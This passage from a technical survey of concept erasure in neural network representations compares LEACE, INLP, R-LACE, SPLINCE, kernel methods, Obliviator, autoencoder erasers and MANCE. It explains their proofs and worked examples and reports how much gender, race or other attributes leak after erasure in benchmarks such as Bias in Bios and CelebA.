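Perfect erasure requires knowing how X is distributed within each group, which nobody can estimate reliably for vectors with hundreds of numbers. Linear erasure only has to stop classifiers that take a weighted sum of those numbers from detecting the concept. A formula that uses only averages and covariances achieves this weaker goal exactly. Nonlinear classifiers can still find the concept afterwards, and sometimes even the predictions of an ordinary linear classifier reveal it.

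### Why equal averages are enough

*LEACE* proves that three statements about a representation Z and a concept A are equivalent:

1. For every convex loss, no linear predictor of A from Z has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction.
2. Every group has the same average vector.
3. Every number in Z has zero covariance with membership of every group.

A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. It is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of the two penalties. The usual losses for linear and logistic regression are convex.

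If every group has the same average vector μ, a linear predictor b + w·z has the same average prediction, b + w·μ, in every group. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss in each group is at least the loss from predicting b + w·μ. Always predicting b + w·μ therefore does at least as well as the original predictor.

For the converse, consider logistic regression with two groups. The best constant prediction is p, the share of people with A = 1. If we start from this constant and add a small weight vector w, the average loss changes by approximately

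−w · Cov(Z, A) = −p(1 − p) w · (μ₁ − μ₀).

If the averages differ, a small w in the direction of μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, so the constant is not the best predictor. The equation also shows that, for two groups, zero covariance is equivalent to equal averages.

### The smallest linear edit

An affine eraser has the form Z = PX + b, where P is a matrix. With two groups, it achieves linear erasure exactly when P sends the difference between the group averages, d = μ₁ − μ₀, to zero. Many matrices do this. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, chooses the one that changes X the least:

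Z = X − W⁺QW(X − E[X]).

The formula works from right to left:

- X − E[X] centres the data.
- W = (Σ^½)⁺, where Σ is the covariance matrix of X, "whitens" the data, so that all directions have the same variance and no two are correlated.
- Q keeps only the whitened directions that covary with the concept.
- W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the eraser subtracts the result from X.

For two groups and an invertible Σ, this simplifies to

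Z = X − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(X − E[X])] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d].

The fraction is a linear estimate of how far X lies from one group toward the other. LEACE subtracts that multiple of d from the vector.

Of all affine maps that equalise the group averages, LEACE gives the lowest mean squared distance between Z and X. This holds however the directions are weighted, so nobody has to decide in advance which ones matter most. With k groups, LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions.

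Deleting the offending direction by orthogonal projection can change a representation more than necessary, although earlier methods assumed it was the best edit. A four-point example adapted from *LEACE* shows this. Let Y and A be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let X = (Y, Y + A). The averages of X for the two values of A differ only in the second coordinate. Deleting that coordinate gives (Y, 0), with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces it with the best estimate from the first coordinate, which gives (Y, Y) and a mean squared change of 1. In this example, linear erasure is also perfect, since the result keeps Y and contains nothing about A.

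The result is very different if X is a single number and the group averages are +1 and −1. An affine map Z = cX + b puts the new averages 2c apart, so making them equal requires c to be zero, which gives every input the same output. Suppose one group has the values −1.5 and −0.5, the other has 0.5 and 1.5, and all four are equally likely. A nonlinear eraser can add 1 to the negative values and subtract 1 from the positive ones. This erases the group perfectly and keeps one bit of information, while the affine eraser keeps none. Linear erasure is a weaker goal than complete erasure, but it can remove more information if the eraser must also be affine. Losing one direction out of several hundred usually matters much less, unless a task depends on that direction.

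*LEACE* tests the method on Bias in Bios, using vectors from the language model BERT. Erasure lowered the accuracy of occupation predictions from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their occupation fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, reversing about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap.

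### Erasers that train a classifier first

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a 2020 method by Ravfogel and colleagues, trains one linear classifier after another and deletes the direction each one uses.

INLP needs more than one round because the most predictive direction is generally not the difference between the group averages. In the four-point example, subtracting the first coordinate from the second gives A exactly, so the first classifier uses that direction. Deleting it leaves the sum of the coordinates, 2Y + A. The group averages still differ along this direction, so INLP deletes it in the second round and nothing remains, whereas LEACE kept Y in full.

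INLP can remove many directions from real vectors too. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to erase gender from BERT vectors of biographies. Accuracy at predicting occupations fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the gap between men and women fell from 0.184 to 0.095. *LEACE* compares its own method with INLP at removing parts of speech, a concept with 18 values. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and a linear classifier could still beat guessing.

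*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tests a simpler alternative, a single orthogonal projection that deletes the difference between the averages. On word embeddings, it hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of random words. INLP did better on one test of stereotyped associations, but most of its effects appeared after gender was hidden from linear classifiers. The paper gives this as a reason to doubt that the extra rounds remove subtler forms of bias.

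R-LACE (*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*) fixes the number of directions to remove in advance and searches for the best ones. It alternates between improving a linear classifier and adjusting the projection to raise that classifier's loss. The search is difficult because the set of projections of a given rank is not convex, so R-LACE searches a larger convex set that includes averages of projections, then converts the result to a true projection. In *LEACE*'s comparison on biographies, R-LACE came close to hiding gender completely with a small edit, but LEACE was about 100 times faster.

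*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) groups INLP and R-LACE together as "predictive" methods, because they count as successful when a classifier can no longer predict the concept. LEACE works directly with covariances, so it needs no search and its edits are small enough for it to be used at every layer of a language model, which is called concept scrubbing.

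### What equal averages leave behind

Suppose two equally common groups both have an average of zero, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other 3. LEACE would leave this data unchanged because the averages already match. A classifier that squares the value and guesses the wider group whenever the square exceeds about 2.5 is right 74% of the time.

Much smaller differences are enough in a long vector. If the two groups' standard deviations are 1 and 1.1, the best possible classifier using a single number is right only 52% of the time. But if a vector has 768 independent numbers that all differ in this way, a classifier that adds up their squares identifies the group correctly about 97% of the time.

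He and colleagues measured how much remains in practice. They used four image models and 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 face photographs. For each pair, they erased one attribute with LEACE and trained attackers to recover it. They report AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Reader after LEACE | AUROC for the erased attribute |
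|---|---|
| Linear classifier, tested on the data used to fit the eraser | 0.500 |
| Linear classifier, tested on new faces | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, tested on new faces | 0.863–0.903 |

The small leak to linear classifiers arises because the eraser estimates the averages from a sample. If the original difference is large compared with the sampling error, the squared difference that remains on new data is roughly proportional to the number of entries in the vector divided by the number of examples. More data reduces this leak, but the neural network can still recover the concept from differences that LEACE does not try to remove. Simai and colleagues likewise state that a nonlinear probe can readily recover the concept after any of the linear methods.

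### Linear classifiers can leak the concept too

Take the previous section's loan example, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other have the positive label. Code both A and Y as +1 or −1, make the groups equally common, and let X = (Y, A), so that the network stores the label and the group separately. LEACE sets the second coordinate to zero and changes the first to Y − 0.6A:

| Group | Label | Share of all people | Erased value |
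|---|---|---|---|
| A = +1 | positive | 40% | 0.4 |
| A = +1 | negative | 10% | −1.6 |
| A = −1 | positive | 10% | 1.6 |
| A = −1 | negative | 40% | −0.4 |

Both groups have an average of zero, so the erasure satisfies the theorem. Logistic regression trained to predict the group from the erased value would return a constant. But the four values are all different, so a nonlinear classifier can identify the group every time. Even the sign of the value identifies the group 80% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem because the theorem covers convex losses, and the number of wrong guesses is not a convex loss.

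The sign also gives the correct label for everyone. Under perfect erasure, the two groups' error rates would add up to at least 60%, but here they add up to zero. Linear erasure avoids those errors only because Z still contains information about the group.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, proved that a linear classifier's predictions on a two-class task do not reveal A if Z meets a stricter condition than equal averages. Classifiers that draw a straight boundary and assign one fixed level of confidence to each side must also be unable to infer A from Z. A two-class prediction only shows which side of a boundary z lies on, so one of these classifiers could already infer anything about A that the prediction reveals. The loan example fails this condition because the boundary at zero separates the groups with 80% accuracy.

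The guarantee does not extend to tasks with more classes. In the first section's square, each group occupies one diagonal. With both coordinates measured from the centre, a four-class linear classifier can compute the scores z₁ + z₂, −z₁ + z₂, −z₁ − z₂ and z₁ − z₂, and choose the class with the highest. The chosen class identifies the corner, and therefore the group, even though every score has the same average in both groups. This is possible because choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step.

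Ravfogel and colleagues prove a more general version for data in which straight boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one group. Such data always allows a multi-class classifier whose predictions reveal almost the whole bit. The classifier is built for this purpose, so the proof doesn't show that a classifier trained for an ordinary task would reveal as much. But it refutes an earlier argument that a linear output layer, such as the one a language model uses to choose its next word, cannot recover a linearly erased concept.

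### The cost for a linear task

In the loan example, LEACE equalised the groups' overall averages by introducing a difference between people with the same label. Those with a positive label have the value 0.4 in one group and 1.6 in the other. He and colleagues prove that an eraser cannot equalise the groups' averages both overall and among people with the same label if the label and the concept are correlated and the label's two classes still have different averages.

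The shift did no harm in the example because the labels remained perfectly separable, but real scores are noisy. Suppose that within each group, the positive and negative scores follow bell curves whose averages are two standard deviations apart. A random positive case then scores higher than a random negative one from the same group 92% of the time. After the shift, this falls to 71% when the positive case comes from the group with the high base rate and the negative case from the other group. In the loan example, these make up 64% of all pairs of one positive and one negative case.

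The same problem arises with the chest X-rays. In He and colleagues' data, 88% of images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without one. They tested LEACE and a task-conditional variant, TC-LEACE, which equalises the averages separately among images with and without a collapsed lung.

| AUROC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
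| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE hides the tube from linear classifiers, but it also reduced the linear classifier's performance on the diagnosis far more than the neural network's. A stronger attacker could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the lost performance without revealing noticeably more about the tube within a diagnosis. But it lets a classifier infer the tube from the diagnosis, which may be acceptable to a hospital that is sharing the diagnosis anyway.

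TC-LEACE needs examples of every combination of label and concept, and only about 1% of the images had a tube but no collapsed lung. It also helped little on the CelebA pairs, most of which were only weakly correlated.

The conflict may also explain why the gender gap returned when the LEACE researchers refitted their occupation classifier. Even when the averages for men and women are equal overall, they can differ among surgeons or nurses, so a new classifier can still treat men and women in the same occupation differently.

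### When the probe learns the task instead

Another problem with INLP is that its classifier may learn the wrong features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, consider a network that stores task features and concept features in separate coordinates, where the concept features alone predict the concept perfectly. A classifier trained to maximize the margin between the groups will still use the task features if they help to separate the cases nearest the boundary.

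INLP then deletes a slanted direction that mixes the task with the concept. If one axis stores profession and the other stores gender, this deletion can put two people with the same profession but different genders on opposite sides of the profession boundary. A classifier that ignored gender before the edit may therefore depend on it afterwards. Later rounds can't undo the mixing, and enough of them can delete everything in the representation.

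To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained task classifiers only on examples with the same concept value, so the concept could not help predict the task label. They then froze each classifier and applied INLP to its input vectors. A good eraser should have left the classifier's accuracy unchanged.

One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever contradiction and negation were correlated in INLP's training data, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Accuracy fell below 60% on two Twitter datasets where the concept was the author's gender or race.

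Stopping INLP early did not reliably help. In a test on artificial sentences, the task was to detect number words and the concept to remove was sentence length. When the two labels agreed in 80% of cases, the classifier's accuracy began to drop after several rounds of INLP. By then, changing a sentence's length changed the predicted probability by about 0.25, which was more than before INLP.

Freezing the classifier makes this a severe test, because retraining can adapt to some of the mixing. But Ravfogel and colleagues did retrain the last layer in the original INLP experiments, which predicted the sentiment of tweets after erasing the author's race, and accuracy still fell more when race and sentiment were more strongly correlated. When Black authors had written half of the positive tweets, accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When they had written 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative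 ones, it fell from 84% to 67%.

Kumar and colleagues found a different failure in adversarial training, the method that Zhao and Gordon used on the census data. They proved that two versions of the network can defeat the adversary equally well even though one still uses the concept. That version can separate the task labels by a wider margin, so training is more likely to produce it.

They measured a classifier's dependence on the concept by how much its accuracy dropped on examples that reversed the usual correlation, relative to a classifier that did not use the concept. On the sentence task, adversarial training reduced this dependence but left a substantial amount, and on the Twitter data it made no significant difference. It also caused a sentence classifier that had not relied on negation to start relying on it.

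LEACE does not train a probe, so it avoids INLP's surplus rounds, but it still mixes coordinates. In the loan example, the network stored Y and A in separate coordinates, and LEACE replaced Y with Y − 0.6A.

### Protecting a task known in advance

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a requirement to LEACE for cases where the engineer knows the task. Their method is now called SPLINCE, although the first version of the paper used the name SPLICE. The matrix P must satisfy two conditions:

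P · Cov(X, A) = 0 and P · Cov(X, Y) = Cov(X, Y).

The first is LEACE's condition, and the second preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label. For a two-valued concept and label, both can hold only if the two covariance vectors are not parallel. If they are parallel, deleting one deletes the other. Among the matrices that satisfy both conditions, SPLINCE chooses the one that changes X the least:

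P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW.

Here W whitens the data as before, and Uᵀ drops the directions that covary with the concept. The factor V(UᵀV)⁻¹ rebuilds a vector from what is left, using directions V that include those of the task. Choosing V = U gives LEACE.

In the loan example, LEACE outputs (Y − 0.6A) · (1, 0), and SPLINCE outputs about 1.56(Y − 0.6A) · (1, 0.6). Both contain Y − 0.6A, but SPLINCE scales it up and places it along a different direction. This restores the covariance with Y but raises the mean squared change from 1.4 to 2.1.

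The stretching makes no difference to a linear classifier retrained on the erased vectors. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections delete the same directions, a classifier trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes identical predictions after either one. A reversible linear map connects the two sets of vectors, so the classifier can compensate by adjusting its weights. He and colleagues confirmed this on the chest X-rays, where SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 for retrained linear classifiers. SPLINCE therefore does not recover any linear information that LEACE loses.

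SPLINCE can help when the classifier has a penalty on its weights, because the penalty discourages the classifier from using weak signals. Holstege and colleagues tested this by erasing gender from biographies while predicting whether the person was a professor, and by erasing language from online comments while predicting whether they were toxic. They varied the correlation between label and concept in the training data and removed it from the test data. As the correlation grew, SPLINCE achieved higher accuracy than LEACE, both overall and for the combination of label and concept with the lowest accuracy.

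It can also help when the next layer stays frozen, as it usually does in a language model. In another experiment, the researchers tried to stop Llama models from using stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". They measured how much a one-unit increase in a profession's factual or stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word. For stereotypes, the multiplier fell from between 3.6 and 4.0 to between 0.79 and 0.88 with either method, where 1 would mean no effect. The results for factual gender differed more:

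| Model | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLINCE kept more of the factual signal than LEACE in all three models, but it also made the Llama 2 models rely on factual gender far more than before. Preserving a covariance therefore does not necessarily preserve a model's behaviour. In a second test, where the models had to identify the profession a pronoun referred to, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other methods in two of the three models. Holstege and colleagues report that it sometimes fails in a model's middle layers, and they have no theory that predicts when it will outperform LEACE.

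## How close do nonlinear methods come to the limit?

Linear erasure equalises only the groups' averages, so a nonlinear classifier can still use any other difference between the groups. Nonlinear erasers try to remove those differences too. Some earlier ones left the concept readable to any classifier unlike the one they had trained against. Others hid the concept better but destroyed much of the other information. Three methods from 2026 do better on both counts, although no proof covers the erasers that their training produces.

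### Erasing in one kernel space

A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two vectors are. It equals the dot product of two longer vectors of features computed from x and x′. For a single number x, a quadratic kernel has the features 1, x and x², apart from scaling. A linear classifier using these features can separate a narrow group from a wide one, which it could not do from x alone. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), has infinitely many features.

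This suggests computing the features first and then erasing the concept from them linearly. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* does this by training a projection against a classifier, as R-LACE does. The projection removes one direction from an approximate feature space with 1,024 dimensions. A neural network then produces a vector in the original representation space whose features resemble the projected ones.

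Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel could tell male-biased from female-biased words more than 99% of the time. After erasure, the result depended on which classifier tried:

| Kernel used to erase gender | Same kernel | Polynomial kernel with other settings | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 97% |
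| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 97% |
| Equal mix of kernels | 49% | 98% | 97% |

A small example shows why the protection doesn't transfer. Suppose one group takes the values −1 and 1 equally often, and the other takes 0 half the time and −√2 and √2 a quarter of the time each. Both groups have an average of 0 and an average square of 1, so every feature of the quadratic kernel has the same average in both. Logistic regression on those features can't improve on a constant prediction. But the groups have no values in common, so a more flexible classifier can identify the group every time.

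Erasure with the Gaussian kernel is incomplete, even though the kernel has enough features to detect any difference between two distributions. The projection acts on the features, and usually no vector has exactly the projected features, so the network that converts them back can only approximate them. In the experiment, even the Gaussian classifier could still identify gender 69% of the time.

The kernel method did little damage to the rest of the representation. The correlation between the embedding and human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. On Bias in Bios, accuracy at predicting occupations fell from 76.9% to 74.2%. A measure of stereotyped associations roughly halved, but the linear kernel reduced it as much as the nonlinear kernels did.

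Adversarial training has a similar weakness, because it protects only against the network used as the adversary. Simai and colleagues note that a classifier trained afterwards may still recover the concept.

### Spreading the vectors out, or cutting dimensions

FaRM and KRaM train a neural network to spread out the vectors within each group. According to Saillenfest and Lemberger, this removes the correlations between members of the same group, so the groups become harder to tell apart. But the spreading ignores which vectors have similar meanings.

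In the comparison with MUtE, FaRM and KRaM both lowered occupation accuracy on Bias in Bios by at least 24 points, but lowered sentiment accuracy on tweets by less than 3 points. The tweet vectors came from a network trained to recognise sentiment, which may be why sentiment accuracy fell so little. The erasure was also incomplete. When Saillenfest and Lemberger ran both methods on Bias in Bios, a small neural network could still identify gender 58.8% of the time after FaRM and 56.4% after KRaM, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the larger group.

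Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method, LEOPARD, measures the difference between the groups directly. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the groups' average features:

MMD² = E[k(z₀, z₀′)] + E[k(z₁, z₁′)] − 2E[k(z₀, z₁)].

Here z₀ and z₀′ are random members of one group, and z₁ and z₁′ are random members of the other. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution. In the example above, where the quadratic kernel gives an MMD of zero, a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives MMD² = 0.036. LEOPARD applies the kernel to the erased vectors themselves, so it doesn't have to convert features back into vectors.

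The eraser is a single orthogonal projection, and the user chooses how many dimensions it keeps. It worked best after LEACE had removed the linear signal. Keeping 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions reduced accuracy at predicting gender to 55.9% and left accuracy at predicting occupation at 65.5%. Both results were better than those of FaRM and KRaM. Keeping 50 dimensions lowered both accuracies to 54.1%.

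On the tweets, LEOPARD did worse than FaRM and KRaM. When it kept only 15 of 300 dimensions, a classifier could still identify race 57.2% of the time, and sentiment accuracy fell to 70.2%. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that this happens because, if the network encodes a concept nonlinearly across many directions, the projection has to delete them all, along with everything else they contain.

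### Obliviator

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, replace the projection with a neural network. They measure leakage with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). If Z and A are independent, any function of Z has zero covariance with any function of A. HSIC adds up the squares of these covariances over a complete set of functions defined by two kernels, one for Z and one for A. From n examples, one can estimate it as

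HSIC = (1/n²) · trace(KHLH),

where K holds the similarity of every pair of erased vectors, L holds the similarity of every pair of concept labels, and H subtracts the averages. With Gaussian kernels, the true value of HSIC is zero exactly when Z and A are independent. For a concept with two values, HSIC is simply MMD² multiplied by a constant that depends on the group sizes. Obliviator and LEOPARD therefore pursue the same goal with different erasers.

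Obliviator works in rounds, each with two steps:

1. Train a small network to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept. The training also raises the HSIC between the output and what should survive: the original vector, the vector from the start of the round and, if available, the task labels.
2. Compute new features of the output that covary as strongly as possible with the things to be kept, while having zero covariance with the concept. This is an eigenvalue problem, so it needs no further trial-and-error training. The new features are the input to the next round.

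The second step helps because the training goals conflict. HSIC combines strong and weak signals into one number, so training can remove a weak signal that matters for the task. The new features make such signals easier to preserve in the next round.

Training a single network without the rounds did not remove gender completely. With four hidden layers, it reduced neural-network classifiers to chance, but a support vector machine (a kernel-based classifier) could still identify gender about 80% of the time. Akbari and colleagues therefore report the accuracy of the best of ten classifiers (three neural networks and seven support vector machines) and continue until it is close to the accuracy of always guessing the larger group.

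The researchers tested Obliviator on Bias in Bios and two sets of tweets called DIAL. In DIAL, the concept is race, inferred from dialect, and the task is to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentions another user. Obliviator reduced the accuracy of predicting the concept to near chance on all three datasets. The best earlier method left it 8 to 12 points above chance with unmodified BERT vectors and no task labels, and 12 to 14 points above when BERT was adapted to the task and the erasure methods used task labels.

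With task labels, Obliviator could erase race from the tweets with very little loss on the task. The loss was larger for occupations. It was also larger without task labels, because the method then has to preserve the task indirectly by preserving the original vector.

The last few percentage points of leakage took the longest to remove. Without occupation labels, lowering gender-prediction accuracy on BERT vectors from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds. Lowering it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds, two-thirds of the total time.

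Zero HSIC is proven to mean independence only when HSIC is computed exactly over the whole population. Obliviator estimates HSIC from a sample and replaces the Gaussian kernel's infinite set of features with a few thousand random ones. Two different distributions can have the same average for every feature in a finite set, so even a value of zero in training would not prove that the concept is gone.

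### Rebuilding the vector from what is left

Simai and colleagues object to using HSIC to decide what to keep. With a fixed Gaussian kernel, multiplying all the erased vectors by a tiny number makes their HSIC with the originals almost zero, although no information is lost. Obliviator rescales its vectors to avoid this problem, but its choice of what to preserve still depends on the kernel.

Their alternative is an autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder turns X into Z, and the decoder tries to rebuild X from Z and the true concept value A. Training minimises

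average ‖X − decoder(Z, A)‖² + λ · HSIC(Z, A).

A larger λ gives more weight to erasure. The method needs concept labels for training, but no task labels. Once trained, the encoder does not need A as input.

The decoder rebuilds X from Z and A because exact reconstruction means that Z and A together determine X. If Z is also independent of A, it keeps H(X|A) bits of information about X, the most that any perfect eraser can keep.

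This argument holds even if the remaining content, U, depends on A. Independence guarantees that the best case is possible, since Z = U would then meet both conditions. Without it, such an eraser may not exist. In the earlier example with group probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), every perfect deterministic eraser had a constant output, and no decoder could rebuild X from that.

Simai and colleagues tested what happens as the assumption gradually fails, using artificial data in which U consists of three independent, normally distributed numbers. They produced A by mixing the first number with noise and cutting the result into four equal-sized classes. A ranged from pure noise to the exact quartile of the first number.

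At all nine settings, a classifier did no better than the 25% expected from guessing. The two numbers unrelated to A remained almost perfectly recoverable from Z, while the first number became gradually harder to recover as its link with A grew stronger. The loss was therefore confined to information that overlapped with A.

The same experiment tested counterfactuals, which the decoder produces when it receives a different value of A. Their mean squared error rose from 0.011 to 0.206 as the link grew stronger, still far below the error of about 1.5 from leaving the vector unchanged. But a classifier assigned every counterfactual to the new class at every setting, so its output did not reflect the growing error.

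Simai and colleagues prove that the counterfactuals are exact if reconstruction is perfect, independence holds, and no rearrangement of the values of U leaves their distribution unchanged. The last condition can hold for a discrete U in which every value has a different probability. It never holds for a continuous U, because some rearrangement always leaves the distribution unchanged, such as rotation when the values form a disc, so the theory doesn't determine which members of different groups a trained network will match.

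They also give a guarantee for an imperfect decoder. Suppose its mean squared error is ε, and an error in X causes an error at most L times as large in U. Someone who knows Z and A can then recover U with a mean squared error of at most L²ε. This guarantee covers only what information survives, so it holds even if Z reveals the concept completely.

In tests by Simai and colleagues on vectors from four language models, the autoencoder kept much more information about occupations than Obliviator did at similar levels of gender leakage. The table gives approximate figures. The range for Obliviator covers its versions with and without occupation labels.

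| Source of the vectors | Gender accuracy after erasure | Occupation accuracy, autoencoder | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Always guessing "male" would be right 53.7% of the time, so the Llama result is still some way from complete erasure. Simai and colleagues trained each configuration with five random seeds and reported the run with the best tradeoff, so a typical run may do worse.

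They also tested directly whether Z was independent of race on new tweets, by comparing the HSIC between Z and race with its values after shuffling the race labels. They ran this test on 20 separate samples of each size. If Z and race were independent, about one sample in 20 would fail by chance.

| Samples that failed the independence test | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
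| Original BERT vectors | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Autoencoder, mention task | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Autoencoder, sentiment task | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The erased vectors therefore still depend on race, though HSIC is at least 67 times lower than before erasure. Unlike the eraser in the theorem, this network does not achieve exact independence.

### Keeping edits close to real vectors

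Obliviator's output can have a different length from the original vector, so it may not fit back into the language model that produced it. *MANCE* (July 2026) presents a method that edits each vector in its original space. The method assumes that the vectors of real inputs lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An edit along this surface should damage other concepts less than one that leaves it.

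The method repeats four steps for 60 rounds:

1. Use a small neural network that predicts the concept to find the direction in which moving the vector changes the prediction fastest. The network is retrained every eight rounds.
2. Find the vector's nearest neighbours among the unedited vectors, and the main directions in which they vary.
3. Keep only the part of the prediction's direction that lies along these local directions, and give more weight to those with more variation.
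4. Reduce the vector's component along the resulting direction, moving it by no more than a tenth of its average distance from its neighbours.

The best version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and deletes the two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most.

The researchers tested it in 119 settings. Of these, 39 used text, with 13 language models and three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). The other 80 used face photographs from CelebA, with 40 attributes to erase and two sets of control attributes to preserve for each. For every method, they set a limit on how much accuracy the control tasks could lose, then chose the step with the least leakage within that limit.

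| Method, 39 text settings | Leakage, loss up to 1 point | Settings at chance | Leakage, loss up to 5 points | Settings at chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 points | 5 | 18.6 points | 5 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 points | 13 | 4.0 points | 13 |
| MANCE++ without the manifold restriction | 5.7 points | 7 | 10.0 points | 11 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 points | 19 | 0.0 points | 34 |

The leakage averages include only the settings in which a method stayed within the limit. MANCE++ did so in 33 settings at the stricter limit and 38 at the looser one. The largest improvement was for gender, where MANCE++ reduced leakage to chance on 12 of the 13 models while losing at most 5 points of occupation accuracy. Obliviator did so on none.

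However, the experiment favours low leakage figures in two ways. The researchers chose the best step using the same test data they used to report the results. They also measured leakage with a small neural network, the same kind of classifier that MANCE trains against. The kernel experiments showed that such a test is little guide to whether other classifiers can recover the concept. *MANCE* describes the figures as measurements under a fixed test and does not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

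The comparisons are also less clear than they look in the table. The version without the manifold restriction also dropped the individual limit on how far each vector could move, so the manifold restriction may not explain all of the difference between it and MANCE++. For Obliviator, the paper gives inconsistent counts of the settings that stayed within the 1-point limit, 39 in one comparison and 13 in another.

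### Does the cost come from the model or the world?

Akbari and colleagues found that erasing gender using occupation labels reduced accuracy much less on DeepSeek vectors than on BERT vectors. They take this as a strong sign that the tradeoff is a "diagnostic of the specific model's learned dependencies" and does not necessarily reflect an inherent link in the real world.

This is plausible for much of the measured loss. The base-rate bound allows up to 89.5% occupation accuracy on Bias in Bios after perfect erasure, and every result above is below that. A model that stores gender and occupation more separately, or a better eraser, can therefore lose less accuracy. On BERT vectors, the autoencoder kept 13 to 18 points more occupation accuracy than Obliviator with nearly the same gender leakage, so most of Obliviator's loss there was avoidable.

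The bound depends only on how occupations are distributed among men and women, so no model can avoid it. It matters more as models improve. A representation that predicted every occupation correctly would have to lose at least 10.5 points of accuracy, while one that started at 80% might lose nothing. In the experiments by Simai and colleagues, the autoencoder reduced occupation accuracy from 80.5% to about 74% for BERT and from 84.8% to about 76% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek remained more accurate but lost slightly more.

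Obliviator's fairness results also suggest that the erasure on DeepSeek was incomplete. If Z were independent of gender, a classifier would predict each occupation equally often for men and women. After erasure, these rates still differed by an average of 0.0120 per occupation, down from 0.0205. Over 28 occupations, this is a total variation distance of 0.17, compared with 0.227 for the true occupations. Someone who saw only the predicted occupations could guess gender correctly 58% of the time in a group with equal numbers of men and women. If these figures come from the end of the erasure, the remaining leakage lowers the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates from 0.227 to about 0.06, which would help explain why accuracy fell so little.

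The photographs allow a more direct comparison, because the image model and the erased attributes stay the same while the control attributes change. When the controls were the five attributes least correlated with the erased one, MANCE++ stayed within a 1-point loss for 39 of the 40 attributes. With the five most correlated controls, it did so for only 19. It is hard to erase "male", for example, without affecting "wearing lipstick". The loss from erasure therefore varied with the correlations in the data.

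Akbari and colleagues created such a correlation themselves, using skewed samples of tweets like those in the INLP experiments. The table shows sentiment accuracy as Obliviator made race harder to read:

| Share of each sentiment's tweets in its more common dialect | Before erasure | Race accuracy 75% | Race accuracy 65% | Race accuracy 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
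| 60% | 75.6% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

They attribute the growing loss to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of how race and the vectors are related in general. But even a perfect estimate for the skewed data would not remove the loss. If the two sentiments are equally common, the 80% split has the same base rates as the loan example, so perfect erasure on that data forces the two groups' error rates to add up to at least 60%. This loss is avoidable only because the researchers created the correlation, so an eraser fitted to a balanced sample would not have to remove it. The link between gender and occupation would remain in any representative sample of the biographies.

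## Can anyone verify that a concept is gone?

Most of the evidence for practical erasers comes from probes. If a probe recovers the concept on new data, the eraser has not removed it completely. If the probe does no better than chance, we know only that this probe, trained on this much data, could not recover the concept.

### A classifier trained afterwards

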